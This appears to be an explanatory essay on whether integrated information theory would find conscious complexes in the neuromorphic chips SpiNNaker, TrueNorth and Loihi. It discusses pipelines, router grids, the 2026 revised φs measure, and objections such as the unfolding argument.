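Handshakes are not specific to brain-like hardware either. Davies's 2022 slides trace Loihi's design method to Fulcrum Microsystems, which Intel acquired, and to five generations of Ethernet switches. A network switch would also have much of whatever φs a set of handshake controllers has.

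### Several neurons in the pipeline at once

The two-neuron circuit in the worked example overlapped its work slightly, moving one result into a buffer while the shared circuit read the next register. Loihi overlaps much more. The axon block may send neuron 6's spike while the neuron circuit updates neuron 7 and the core reads neuron 8's state from memory. WikiChip's *Loihi* describes the core's main blocks as operating largely independently, with little control synchronisation.

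The argument from unread memory, which gave zeros for SpiNNaker and TrueNorth, still applies to nearly all the neurons here. Loihi's memories have several banks, so the core can read a few words at once. Even if 20 neurons were in the pipeline together, the other 1,004 stored states would be in memory, and none of their bits could form a complex with any other unit at that moment. An asynchronous chip has no clock cycle to use as the hardware step, but the argument works for any step too short for the core to fetch another neuron's state.

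The answer for the few neurons in progress is less certain than on the other chips. Neuron 6's potential determines whether it fires, and if it does, the axon block may be busy long enough to delay neuron 7. Neuron 7's numbers will then replace neuron 6's in the later stage. A set made up of the storage cells that hold both neurons' numbers and the controllers between them could therefore have parts that influence each other in both directions, and its φs might be above zero.

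Such a set would be an odd candidate for a complex of neurons, because its units are the pipeline's storage cells, which hold numbers from neurons 6 and 7 now and from neurons 7 and 8 about ten nanoseconds later. A later stage affects an earlier one only by delaying it, so the connection is narrow, and smaller sets inside a single stage might well have higher integrated information and exclude the larger set. Settling this would require the gate-level design of the controllers.

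Loihi also links neighbouring entries on a core more directly. Users can combine several of a core's 1,024 neuron slots, called compartments, into one larger neuron that imitates a branching dendrite. When the circuit finishes a compartment, it can put the result on a small stack, and a later compartment can take it off in the same tick. One option lets a compartment pass on its current only if another compartment has just fired. A compartment can receive results only from those earlier in the sequence, so this influence is one-way within a tick. Two compartments linked only by the stack therefore have φs = 0.

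### Learning that rewrites the weights

TrueNorth's synapses cannot belong to a larger complex, because the running network never rewrites them. This argument fails for every Loihi synapse that learns, because the core rewrites its weight in memory while the network runs.

A typical rule strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. Davies gives it as

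W(t + 1) = W(t) − A₋ · x₀(t) · y₁(t) + A₊ · x₁(t) · y₀(t)

where x₀ is 1 if the sending neuron fires in this tick and y₀ is 1 if the receiving neuron does. The traces x₁ and y₁ are fading records of each neuron's earlier spikes. Suppose neuron 3 fires, which sets its trace to 100, and neuron 7 fires two ticks later. With a time constant of 20 ticks, the trace has decayed to about 90. If A₊ is 0.1, the weight from neuron 3 to neuron 7 rises by 9, say from 40 to 49, and neuron 3's next spike will have a stronger effect.

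Over many ticks, this creates a loop, because neuron 7's firing changes the weight and the weight affects whether neuron 7 fires. Neuron 3 also influences the weight, but the weight doesn't affect neuron 3 unless the network contains another route back. Learning by itself therefore adds a loop between a neuron and its incoming synapses, but not between the two neurons. Loihi's optional threshold adaptation similarly creates a loop between a neuron and one of its own settings. It raises the threshold when the neuron has been too active and lowers it when the neuron has been too quiet.

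Two neurons that already influence each other through recurrent connections could become more strongly linked as those weights grow, which would make the simulated network more integrated. But in the hardware, a learning engine shared by the whole core has to read the traces and the old weight, compute the new weight and write it back. According to WikiChip, it does this only at set intervals, called learning epochs. Between these updates, a stored weight affects something only when a spike causes the core to read it. Nearly all the weights are therefore unread memory at any moment, so the argument about waiting neurons also applies to them.

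Learning thus adds a loop between memory and the shared circuits. The proof for TrueNorth's synapses therefore does not apply, but learning does not make the neurons or synapses of a Loihi core into one system. Learning also adds a second shared circuit, the engine that every learning synapse on the core depends on.

### Over a whole tick

Using longer steps could again let the neurons count as units, but the rules for macro units raise two difficulties. The first applies only to Loihi. When the chip runs at full speed, each tick lasts as long as its work requires, so one may take 5 microseconds and the next 12. A macro unit covers a fixed number of small steps, so it would not stay aligned with ticks of varying length. Users can avoid this by holding the chip to one tick per millisecond, but then something outside the cores again sets the pace.

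The second difficulty is the same as for TrueNorth. A stored potential can form an admissible macro unit only with the neuron circuit, and only one of the 1,024 neurons could include that circuit. A neuron that included its learning synapses would also need the learning engine. Pipelining doesn't solve this, because the neurons use the same stages in turn, and the rules do not allow a stage to move from one macro unit to another during a macro step.

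Under the published rules, a Loihi core therefore does not contain a complex of its simulated neurons. For the great majority of neurons, which are waiting in memory at any given step, this conclusion is as firm as the one for SpiNNaker. It is weaker for the few in the pipeline, where a small complex may exist around the handshakes. Over a tick or longer, the conclusion has the same weakness as in the worked example.

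### Loihi 2 and its programs

The first Loihi could run only variants of one neuron model. In Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, each neuron model is a short program. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* lists instructions for arithmetic, comparison, memory access and conditional jumps. A program for a leaky neuron might multiply the old potential by a decay factor, add the input and compare the sum with the threshold. If the sum is too low, a conditional jump skips the instruction that sends a spike.

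This makes the core more like SpiNNaker's processor, though the core is still far more specialised. A jump makes the next instruction depend on a neuron's numbers, and that instruction then changes those numbers, so the neuron circuit may contain a small loop like the one around an ordinary program counter. The instructions, like TrueNorth's settings, can't belong to a larger complex as long as nothing rewrites them.

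Loihi 2 also lets a spike carry a number of up to 32 bits that multiplies the weights at its destination. Intel calls this a graded spike and says eight bits are usually enough. One neuron can then affect another more finely, but the number still travels in a packet and passes through the synapse memory and the shared circuit. An eight-bit spike can take 256 values, so a neuron that sends one would not fit into a two-state macro unit.

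Loihi 2 also lets a neuron's program compute a separate learning signal for its own synapses, for example to represent an error. The first Loihi could only broadcast reward signals to groups of synapses. Individual neurons in Loihi 2 therefore have more control over their weights, again through the learning engine.

Up to 8,192 neurons can share a Loihi 2 core, eight times as many as before, in about half the area. Its memory is also more flexible, so the same banks can store neuron states in one network and synapses in another. Davies puts the time for a neuron update at 4.4 nanoseconds, less than half the earlier figure, so a full core would need about 36 microseconds to update all its neurons. The shortest tick has fallen from 1.57 to 0.19 microseconds, partly because the routers now help with barrier synchronisation, but that leaves time for only about 43 neuron updates in a row. Speed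 therefore still trades off against capacity, as one would expect if the neurons take turns. The verdict on a Loihi core applies to Loihi 2 with little change, and a larger share of the neurons is waiting at any moment.

The largest Loihi 2 system is Hala Point, which has 1,152 chips and 140,544 neuron cores. Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons, or 8,192 per core. Intel also says that the neurons communicate directly with one another rather than through memory, which is a reasonable contrast with computers whose processors exchange data through a central memory. Within each core, though, a spike still takes effect when the shared circuit looks up a weight in local memory and adds it to a stored total.

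Reports of a successor to Loihi 2 are doubtful. TokenRing's *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026), a syndicated article, describes a Loihi 3 that Intel supposedly released in January 2026, with 8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses per chip. Intel does not seem to have confirmed this. The synapse figure is also hard to believe, because a single chip would have half as many synapses as all of Hala Point.

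## Whether whole cores and the packet network could form one system

Because the neurons on a core share circuits inside it, they don't form a complex. But each core has its own update circuit, so a chip might still contain a complex whose units are whole cores, or one made up of the routers between them. Either complex would make the chip more than a collection of fragments, though its units would not be simulated neurons.

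### A core as a single unit

A complete core on any of the three chips is not irreducible within, because most of its memory is unread at any moment.

The analyst can avoid this problem by building the unit from a smaller part of the core, such as the loop around a SpiNNaker processor's program counter, or the controller and neuron circuit of a TrueNorth core. That part qualifies if its φs is positive and higher than that of anything inside it. The rules then permit the analyst to assign the core's memory to the unit as background, because no other core uses that memory. The ban on sharing, the main obstacle for neurons, is therefore less of an obstacle for cores.

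But a macro unit has only two states, so treating a TrueNorth core of 256 neurons as one unit would reduce its state to a single bit, such as whether it is about to send a packet. The state of a complex of such units could not indicate which neuron had fired.

The units would also have to influence one another through the routers. Suppose cores A and B are neighbours, each with its own router. If the analyst assigns each router to its own core as background, each router receives only noise from the other, and the cores have no influence on each other. If the analyst assigns both routers to A as background, influence runs only from A to B. The cores can influence each other in both directions only if each router is part of its core's unit. The router and the core's circuit must then form an irreducible whole, although most of the time no packet passes between them.

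The rule against relays is a further difficulty, because a packet from A to a more distant core C does not count if it has to pass through B's router. Even between neighbours, only what A sends in the first hardware step counts, although a tick contains hundreds of neuron updates.

### How the three chips compare

SpiNNaker is the least promising of the three, because the 18 cores on a chip share one router and one large memory. Each of these shared parts can serve only one core, so the cores on a chip are in much the same position as the neurons on a core. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a similar network of six units, in which one hub exchanges signals with all the others. The network split into four single units and a pair that includes the hub.

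TrueNorth's cores do not share routers in this way, but whether two cores influence each other depends on the neural network they run. If no neuron on core B sends spikes to core A, B does not directly influence A.

Loihi comes closest to a complex of cores but does not qualify. Its neighbouring cores exchange barrier messages in every tick, whatever network they run, and a message that reports only that a core has finished would suit a two-state unit. However, the two waves of messages travel in opposite directions at different times, so the cores influence each other both ways only over a whole tick. Each core also sends its message after finishing its work, long after the first hardware step, so the message counts as noise under the published rules.

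Under more generous rules, the cores together would still need a higher φs than the smaller systems inside them. When Marshall and colleagues built up the five-unit cluster in their eight-unit system one unit at a time, intrinsic information rose with each addition, but integrated information peaked only when all five units were included and no weak boundary remained inside the set. Adding another core to a set instead introduces a weak boundary, because it brings in another narrow link.

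### Why grids can have high values

The routers alone might be a better candidate for a single system than the routers and cores together. They form a regular grid of similar parts, with links in both directions and no central hub, the kind of arrangement that tends to have high integrated information under IIT.

A single cut is enough to show why, because the cut that determines φs is the one with the lowest ratio of loss to possible connections severed. No cut can sever more than |S|(|S| − 1) connections in a set of |S| units. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2023) gives the same number as an upper bound on φs. Multiplying it by the ratio at any one cut therefore also gives an upper bound on φs.

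Suppose 4,096 deterministic two-state units form a line, each connected to its neighbours in both directions. Cutting the signals from the left half to the right half disturbs one unit, so the loss is at most 1 ibit. The cut severs 2,048 × 2,048 possible connections, about a quarter of the maximum, so φs must be below 4. If the same units form a 64 × 64 square, the cut crosses 64 links, and the upper bound rises to about 256. The bound stays at 4 for a longer line but grows with the side length of a square grid. A large grid can therefore be more integrated than its parts, although the bound does not show that any particular grid is.

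Φ can grow much faster, as Albantakis and colleagues showed by comparing a six-unit lattice with a copying ring. A later version of the calculation raises the lattice's Φ to 11,452. The lattice's units perform different functions and share some of their inputs and outputs, so many overlapping groups of units have their own causes and effects. Each set of overlapping distinctions can add a relation, so the number of relations can grow exponentially with the number of distinctions.

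Zaeemzadeh and Tononi explain that regularity helps because the total for the relations is highest when distinctions that cover the same number of units have equal integrated information. Dense grids, unlike randomly connected systems, come close to this because many groups of their units have the same pattern of connections. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect Φ to be enormous in the lattice-like areas at the back of the cortex and very low in computers.

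High φs values are also fragile. After a slight change to the lattice, φs was 0.27 for a group of four units and 0.15 for all six, so the full lattice was no longer a complex.

### The conscious grid

In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that, under IIT, a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would, if large enough, be far more conscious than a person. He considered this a refutation of the theory. A week later, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he discussed Tononi's reply.

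Tononi agreed that a large, well-connected network of XOR gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid of them would be too. Aaronson estimated that the integrated information of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, while that of a line of gates stays small at any length. He used an older measure, but the ceilings of 256 and 4 follow the same pattern.

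According to Aaronson, Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts about the brain, not by common sense. Tononi also gave the example of looking at a blank wall, an experience with a rich structure because every point on the wall has a position and a distance from every other point. He held that a grid has causal relations with the same structure, whether its elements are on or off.

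Aaronson replied that a definition of consciousness that gets the clear cases wrong needs replacing, like a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. He also thought it inconsistent to count the cerebellum's apparent lack of consciousness as evidence for the theory while dismissing the same apparent lack in a grid. He added that looking at a rope also gives an experience of ordered points, yet under the theory gates in a line would not be conscious.

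A recent proof weakens the rope objection. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) studies a ring of XOR units, each of which reads itself and the next two units clockwise. If the ring has at least eight units and their number is not divisible by three, it is a complex in every state. Its φs is at least 4, while every smaller set within it has a φs below 4. The proof's inequalities also imply that φs stays below 8 however long the ring is, so Aaronson was right that a one-dimensional arrangement gains little integration from size. But Φ is at least 26 million for a ring of 20 units, when all of them are on, and at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40.

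Under the 2023 version of the theory, a one-dimensional arrangement can have a very large Φ if its ends are joined. This makes the theory's treatment of lines and grids look less arbitrary, but it strengthens Aaronson's original objection, because 40 logic gates are enough for this.

### Routers are not XOR gates

Mayeux's ring and the copying ring have similar shapes but very different values of Φ, so Φ depends on what the units do as well as how they are connected. Changing any one input to an XOR gate changes its output, whatever the other inputs are, but a router responds to its neighbours only when there is a packet to move.

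A router usually has no packet to handle. Suppose each of TrueNorth's million neurons fires ten times a second and sends its spikes to random cores. On a 64 × 64 grid, a packet crosses about 43 links on average, so each router handles about 100 packets per millisecond. Even if each packet took 100 nanoseconds, the router would be idle 99% of the time.

IIT counts what a unit could do, so a router is not ruled out just because it is idle. In a simplified model, however, an idle router could influence its neighbours in only one direction. Each link in the model ends in a buffer that is either empty or holds one packet, and a full buffer passes its packet on if the next buffer is empty. A packet travels along its row first and then along its column, which fits the horizontal and vertical distances in a TrueNorth packet.

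If two successive buffers, X and Y, are both empty, X influences Y, because Y would have received a packet if X had held one. But Y does not influence X, because a full Y could only block a packet in X, and X has none. Influence in an idle grid therefore runs only forwards, and it never returns to its starting point because packets do not turn from a column back into a row. So every set of two or more buffers has φs = 0.

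X and Y can influence each other only when X is full and Y is empty, just before a packet crosses. Three successive buffers cannot all be linked this way, because the middle one would have to be both full and empty. A larger loop across rows and columns would need several packets in the right places at once, so any complex of buffers would probably be small and short-lived.

Choosing whole routers as units would not help. The buffers inside an idle router also have φs = 0 as a set, so the router is not irreducible within. The model leaves out a real router's control circuits, which might add small loops.

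SpiNNaker's routers follow tables, so the same proof does not apply to them. The tables on three chips can send one key from chip A to chip B, a second from B to C, and a third from C back to A. Influence could then run in a loop even through idle routers. But the loop would mostly copy packets, and judging by the copying ring, its Φ would probably be low even if it were a complex.

A grid's regularity can also prevent small sets within it from being complexes. If overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, Albantakis and colleagues exclude all of them and choose the next best set that is unique. A 64 × 64 grid contains 3,969 two-by-two blocks, most of which have identical surroundings when the routers are idle. If these blocks had the highest φs, none of them would be a complex. The whole grid has no other set of its own size to tie with, but to be a complex it would need a higher φs than any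 of its parts.

### What a router complex would leave out

Even if the routers formed a complex, the simulated brain would not determine that complex's structure. On TrueNorth, each packet carries its own destination, so loading a different network changes which packets arrive at the routers but not how the routers respond to them. The routers' transition matrix stays the same, as the 117-unit computer's did when it switched to simulating Rule 110.

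On SpiNNaker the simulated network has more influence on routing, because the software fills the routing tables according to that network's connections. But the software also decides which core holds which neurons, so moving a group of neurons to another chip changes the tables and the traffic without changing the simulated network. Two networks with different weights can also use identical tables.

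Traffic would still affect the cause–effect structure, which depends on the routers' present state, so a busy region might differ from an idle one. But a router handles a packet the same way whether the neuron that sent it represents a colour or a sound. Albantakis and colleagues associate two-dimensional grids with the experience of space. If they are right, a router complex on a chip simulating the auditory cortex might experience something more like empty space than sound.

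### How much anyone can calculate

An exact calculation for a whole chip is infeasible. Even if each of TrueNorth's 4,096 routers were a single two-state unit, there would be about 10¹²³³ candidate sets. The full set alone would have about as many one-way cuts into two parts, and the analyst would have to repeat the search at other grains. According to Mayeux, exact evaluation becomes impractical at roughly a dozen units.

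The transition matrix is easier to obtain for chips than for brains. In their 2025 proposal, Marshall and colleagues point out that one can derive it from a machine's design and update rules. The hard part is searching through sets, cuts and grains. One proposed shortcut uses the pattern of connections to pick out the most promising cuts.

The existing "cut one" approximation is limited to cuts that isolate a single unit's inputs or outputs, which leaves 8,192 cuts for 4,096 units. But on a square grid of XOR gates, it would exclude the cut through the middle, whose ratio of loss to severed connections is about one-sixteenth of the ratio for isolating one gate's inputs. The approximation would give a φs of 1 ibit, while the loss at the middle cut could be as high as 64 ibits.

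Researchers have also proposed simpler substitutes for integrated information, but Marshall and colleagues say nobody has systematically checked them against φs. They therefore consider these measures useful for practical estimates but not for testing the theory.

Bounds are more reliable but often too loose to give a definite answer. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's upper bound on φs for 4,096 units is about 16.8 million ibits, while a single cut through a simple square grid gives a ceiling of 256. Neither bound shows that the value is above zero. Proving that a set is a complex is even harder, because it requires comparing the set with every set that overlaps it.

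Mayeux did this for rings of any permitted size by treating the number of units as a variable, and used Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify every step. A similar proof might be possible for a regular grid of routers, but it would be harder because a router's influence on its neighbours changes with the traffic.

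## Deterministic circuits under the revised measure

Most of the φs values so far come from the 2023 measure, which gives its highest scores to fully reliable logic. The group behind the theory has since revised the formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, *Entropy*, April 2026). The new formula requires a system to leave alternatives open as well as to select one of them. A fully deterministic system leaves none open, so its φs is zero however its units are connected. Digital circuits are very close to fully deterministic, whether or not their neurons share hardware.

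### Alternatives as well as a selection

Mayner and his co-authors start from a unit that always keeps its value. An experimenter can set it to 1, then to 0, and learn that it copies itself. But if the unit is on and nobody intervenes, it must have been on one step earlier and must be on one step later. They conclude that the unit cannot make a difference to itself, because no other state is possible. The 2023 measure gave such a unit 1 ibit.

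The new quantity is intrinsic differentiation:

i_diff = −log₂ p(s′ | s)

Here s is the present state and s′ the effect state. If s′ is certain to follow, differentiation is 0. If it follows half the time, differentiation is 1 ibit. The older quantity, which compares the probability of s′ with chance, remains in the theory as intrinsic specification and still determines which state counts as s′. Both have counterparts on the cause side. The lowest of the four values is the system's intrinsic information, ii, and the new φs is

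φs = min(φ_c, φ_e, ii)

where φ_c and φ_e are the cause-side and effect-side losses at the weakest cut, as before. Taking the minimum follows the same principle as looking for the weakest cut.

As a unit that keeps its value with probability p becomes more reliable, its specification rises from 0 to 1 and its differentiation falls from 1 to 0. Its φs peaks at 0.427 when p = 0.744, where specification and differentiation are equal.

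IIT has always tested causal power by forcing units into states they would not otherwise enter, so one might object that these forced states are sufficient alternatives. Proponents of the revised measure appeal to the intrinsicality postulate, which requires a system's power to hold from its own perspective, because only an outside experimenter ever sees both states of a deterministic copier. That is a reasonable reading of the postulate, but the other terms in the formula still depend on what an experimenter could do.

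### The two-neuron pair again

In the worked example, two neurons, each with its own unit, copied one another with 90% reliability. When both are on, they stay on with probability 0.81, so their differentiation is −log₂ 0.81, or about 0.30 ibits. The loss at the deciding cut is still 1.37, but φs can no longer exceed 0.30.

Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, derives the revised φs for any ring of n units that each copy the previous one with reliability η:

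φs = min{ 2ηⁿ · log₂(2η), −n · log₂ η }

The pair is a ring with n = 2. Tanabe checked the formula for the pair against PyPhi, the standard software for computing integrated information, at 101 levels of reliability and found no discrepancy.

| Reliability of each copy | φs, 2023 measure | Differentiation | φs, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.772 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
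| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The error rate in the last row is illustrative. At 100 megahertz, it amounts to one error per unit about every four months. A chip with a billion such units would still make about a hundred errors a second, so real logic must be more reliable, and its φs must be lower.

Over a whole tick, the shared circuit's registers have the same cap of 0.30 as the dedicated pair, although the rules for macro units do not allow them to be described this way. At the hardware step, when the sequencer runs freely, the revision removes the few remaining complexes. A register that reliably holds its value drops from 1 ibit to 0, and the sequencer's two bits drop from 2 ibits to 0. Each of the half a million memory bits in a SpiNNaker core, which could have been a complex on its own, also drops to 0 if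 it is perfectly reliable.

The revised measure also removes the contrast in the theory's published test case. The four-unit target that the 117-unit computer simulated is deterministic, so its revised φs is zero, the same as the computer's. The two values differ only if one adds some noise to the target. Determinism lowers φs whether or not neurons share a circuit, so a digital chip with a circuit for every neuron would have the same problem.

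### Very small values

No physical circuit is perfectly deterministic, and in IIT the difference between a tiny φs and zero matters a great deal, because a system with a tiny φs is still a complex if the competing systems have even smaller values.

When units are reliable, differentiation is roughly the number of units times their error rate, divided by 0.69, so it grows with the size of the set. By Tanabe's formula, a pair with 99% reliability has a φs of 0.029, and a ring of ten such units has 0.145. The longer the ring, the higher the reliability at which φs peaks, but φs always stays below 1 ibit. With one error in 10¹⁵ steps, φs would be highest in a ring of about 700 trillion units, far more than any chip has.

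*Intrinsic cause-effect power* includes a related test on a network of six units with adjustable noise. The network's φs is highest at intermediate noise levels. The network breaks into pairs when its units are very noisy, but it remains a single complex when they are fairly deterministic, even though its φs is low there.

This weakens the argument from bottlenecks. Under the 2023 measure, the two groups of 20 units with a single wire in each direction between them probably excluded the 40 units together. Suppose every unit makes an error once in a thousand steps. Under the revised measure, differentiation caps each group at about 0.03 ibits and the whole at about 0.06, while the loss at the cut between the groups is still close to 1 ibit. The 40 units together then have the higher value, unless the cause side sets a lower limit. In very reliable hardware, a narrow connection therefore matters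 much less than under the 2023 measure, although a missing connection still gives zero.

The argument from unread memory still holds for the three chips, because it depends on a cut that causes no loss. It is a little less secure than before, because stray electrical coupling between memory cells would slightly change how often a neighbouring cell errs, and that change is no longer obviously negligible when the cap depends on error rates. The conclusions that relied on small sets outscoring larger ones, such as those about Loihi's handshake controllers, are also less settled than before.

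A tiny φs does not imply a tiny Φ, because the revision changes φs but gives no new formula for Φ. With perfect gates, Mayeux's ring of 40 XOR units now has φs = 0, so it is not a complex and has no Φ. If the gates make rare errors, φs is slightly above zero, so the ring could still be a complex, and its Φ could still be enormous by the older formulas. The revision therefore answers Aaronson's objection about conscious grids only for ideal gates.

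### Randomness in the three chips

TrueNorth's neurons get their noise from pseudo-random generators, and its simulator can reproduce that noise exactly. A generator's current state determines its next output, so the transition is deterministic if the analyst includes the generator in the candidate set. At the finest grain, it is still deterministic if the analyst leaves the generator out, because IIT fixes outside units in their actual state when it calculates effects. Random numbers that a SpiNNaker program computes add no differentiation for the same reason. SpiNNaker2's random number circuit would add differentiation only to the extent that it draws on physical noise.

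Most late and dropped packets on SpiNNaker result from traffic, which is part of the machine's present state, though they can look random to a programmer. Drift between timers on different boards is a better candidate for real randomness, since small physical disturbances affect it. Drift can determine whether a packet arrives just before or just after a tick, and therefore which spikes are included in a neuron's update. If a packet had a 10% chance of missing its tick, the more likely outcome would have about 0.15 ibits of differentiation. But differentiation only sets an upper limit on φs, and it adds no connection between two stored potentials that the processor is not reading.

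Loihi's asynchronous circuits have small variations in delay. When two packets reach a router at almost the same moment, electrical noise can determine which goes through first, so the next event is not always certain at a scale of nanoseconds. The barrier messages keep this from affecting the simulated network. The timing noise therefore exists at the scale where Loihi's neurons are numbers in memory, but largely disappears at the scale of a tick, where they might look like units.

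Thermal noise disturbs the voltages in all three chips, but logic gates restore each signal to high or low, so the noise seldom changes a bit. If each of TrueNorth's 5.4 billion transistors were a two-state unit with one error in 10¹⁵ steps, the differentiation of the entire chip would be about 0.000008 ibits. Units smaller than a bit, such as the charges inside a transistor, would be much noisier, but nobody has a transition matrix for a chip at that grain. Analog neuron circuits, which do not restore their signals to high or low, should have more differentiation than digital ones.

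### Whether coarser units restore the alternatives

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi expect macro units often to have more differentiation than their parts. They reason that a macro unit inherits some randomness from its parts, that background conditions can fluctuate during a long step, and that many arrangements of the parts can correspond to the same macro state, which leaves the next macro state uncertain. The published version of *Intrinsic cause-effect power* keeps the preprint's formulas but adds a passage that distinguishes differentiation from indeterminism, on the grounds that a coarse description can supply alternatives "even when the underlying micro dynamics are nearly deterministic".

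For example, suppose a digital neuron has a threshold of 50, its potential is a whole number from 0 to 49, and it is about to receive an input of 12. At the grain of bits, the outcome is certain. If the analyst records only whether the neuron fires, a silent neuron might have any of the 50 potentials, 12 of which lead to a spike. If all 50 are equally likely, the neuron stays silent with probability 0.76, and its differentiation is about 0.40 ibits.

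Fluctuating background conditions can have a similar effect. Under the rules for macro units, a pseudo-random generator that belongs to no macro unit receives noise as input. In the analysis, it would therefore be predictable for the first hardware step and truly random afterwards.

A coarser grain can raise the cap from almost nothing to a substantial fraction of an ibit, but a macro unit's own parts must still have a φs above zero. In an exactly deterministic circuit no set of bits does, so no macro unit exists. In a nearly deterministic circuit, every neuron with its own circuit could qualify as a macro unit, but at most one of the neurons on a shared core could. Dedicated and shared hardware therefore differ again at the coarser grain because of the ban on sharing parts, not because of determinism.

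Coarser units can also have less differentiation. *Intrinsic units* used two noisy units to show that a macro unit can have a higher φs than its parts. When both units are off, each turns on with probability 0.05. The macro unit is on only if both are, which has a probability of about 0.0025, so its next state is almost certain. Mayner and his co-authors reanalysed the example and found that the macro unit has a higher φs than its parts only if each unit's probability of turning on is above 0.096, so at the original 0.05 the parts now score higher.

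The figure of 0.40 for the digital neuron assumes that all 50 potentials are equally likely, but a neuron that has just received a lot of input is probably close to its threshold. Its recent past then helps to predict its next state, even when its present macro state is known. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that IIT's measures are not well defined for descriptions with this kind of memory, because the present state alone does not determine the probabilities of the next one. Assuming that all histories are equally likely does not always help, since the result may not converge as more of the past is included. Their objection matters more under the revised measure, where the uncertainty in a coarse description directly limits φs.

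The requirement also applies to brains. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi point to quantum mechanics as a source of alternatives at the finest grain, but acknowledge that physicists and philosophers still dispute what quantum indeterminism is. If physics turned out to be deterministic at that grain, the revised measure and the rule for macro units would together imply that nothing is conscious. A defender of the theory would then have to change one of them.

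### How settled the revision is

Tononi originated the theory, and Mayner is the first author of the paper that introduced PyPhi, so the revision comes from researchers central to the field. The version of PyPhi that Tanabe used has separate settings for the 2023 and 2026 measures. In June 2026, PyPhi's documentation still listed the 2023 paper as the latest formalism. Barrett and colleagues also treat the 2023 version as current, and Mayeux's proof uses it. Tanabe's October 2026 preprint adopts the new measure. No published reply seems to dispute the revision so far, but the revision is recent, so this is weak evidence of agreement.

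## Same spikes, different verdicts: objections to the theory's answer

Two hypothetical chips run the same network of a million neurons. One, the shared chip, follows TrueNorth's design, with one update circuit for every 256 neurons. The other, the dedicated chip, gives each neuron its own adder, memory and wires to the neurons it targets. Given the same input, both chips produce the same spikes in the same ticks, as TrueNorth and its simulator do.

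Under IIT's published rules, the shared chip has no complex containing two neurons from the same core. The dedicated chip might have a complex that spans many neurons if the network has enough return connections and, under the revised measure, the circuits are noisy enough. If both chips simulated a human brain, IIT could imply a rich experience in one and only fragments in the other. Critics object that no evidence could support such a difference.

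### The unfolding argument

The best-known version of this objection comes from Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*. It applies to every theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, and it has four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on people's reports of their experience.
2. For every network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
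3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that a measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

Suppose a network with feedback and its feed-forward twin both report seeing red. If IIT's proponents grant that the twin is conscious, their theory is false, because the twin has no integrated information. If they deny it, no experiment can support them, which Doerig and colleagues say puts the theory outside science.

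The second premise rests on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input–output function. The feed-forward network usually needs many more neurons, and *Consciousness* accepts the equivalence only for computations with a maximum number of time steps. The comparison between the two chips doesn't depend on the theorems or the limit, because their outputs match exactly for as long as they run. The chip with less integration is also the smaller one, so nobody can dismiss it as too large to build.

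Doerig and colleagues also imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the original tissue, so the person still says that the rain sounds like music. The surgeon could similarly choose between a shared chip and a dedicated one. Either chip would send the same spikes to the rest of the brain, so the person would describe the rain in the same words.

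A designer can also raise integrated information as high as they like without changing a feed-forward network's outputs. They add a device with very high integrated information, such as a large grid of XOR gates, and then a second circuit that undoes the grid's effect on the signal. Such a grid might be a complex if it were added to the shared chip, but it would contain none of the chip's neurons.

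### A tollbooth with and without feedback

*Formalizing Falsification of Causal Structure Theories for Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) illustrates the argument with two digital circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit stores the count in three flip-flops, which are one-bit memory elements, so it has eight states. The circuits differ in which three-bit pattern represents each count.

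For the first circuit, Hanson and Walker assigned the patterns at random: 000 stands for no coins, 110 for one, 010 for two, 101 for three, and so on. To produce this sequence, the logic for the first bit must take the second and third bits as inputs, and the logic for the third must take the first and second. The circuit therefore has feedback, and its Φ is above zero in every state.

The second circuit uses patterns that let influence run in only one direction, which makes Φ zero. Ordinary binary counting has this property. The lowest bit flips with every coin, whatever the other bits are. The middle bit flips if the lowest is 1, and the highest flips if both of the others are 1. The higher bits never affect the lower ones, so cutting the connections from higher bits to lower ones removes nothing.

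Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT makes consciousness depend on how a system encodes a computation. They compare this to claiming that a machine's consciousness depends on its compiled binary code rather than on the function the code carries out. Proponents of IIT published almost the same example with their three counting devices, but they present the difference in integrated information as a consequence of the theory, while Hanson and Walker argue that it falsifies the theory.

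The tollbooths are a cleaner comparison than the two chips. Their states correspond one to one at every step, whereas the shared chip passes through hundreds of intermediate states per tick that the dedicated chip lacks. It might therefore seem less absurd that replacing 256 circuits with one could remove consciousness than that relabelling three bits could.

### What the theory's defenders reply

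IIT's proponents had accepted such cases years before the unfolding argument. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) describes feed-forward "zombie" systems that perform complicated functions without any experience. *What we are is more than what we do* defends this by separating "doing" from "being". A machine can point a camera at a dot on a blank screen, just as a person can look at it, but the person also experiences an extended space full of places. On this view, there is no reason to attribute that experience to the machine unless something in its own structure could account for it.

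SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence that accepts the critics' statements but adds, in effect, "except for consciousness". On this view, two systems with the same outputs can be distinguished only by their consciousness, which is the point in dispute. The defence is consistent but gives critics no new reason to accept it.

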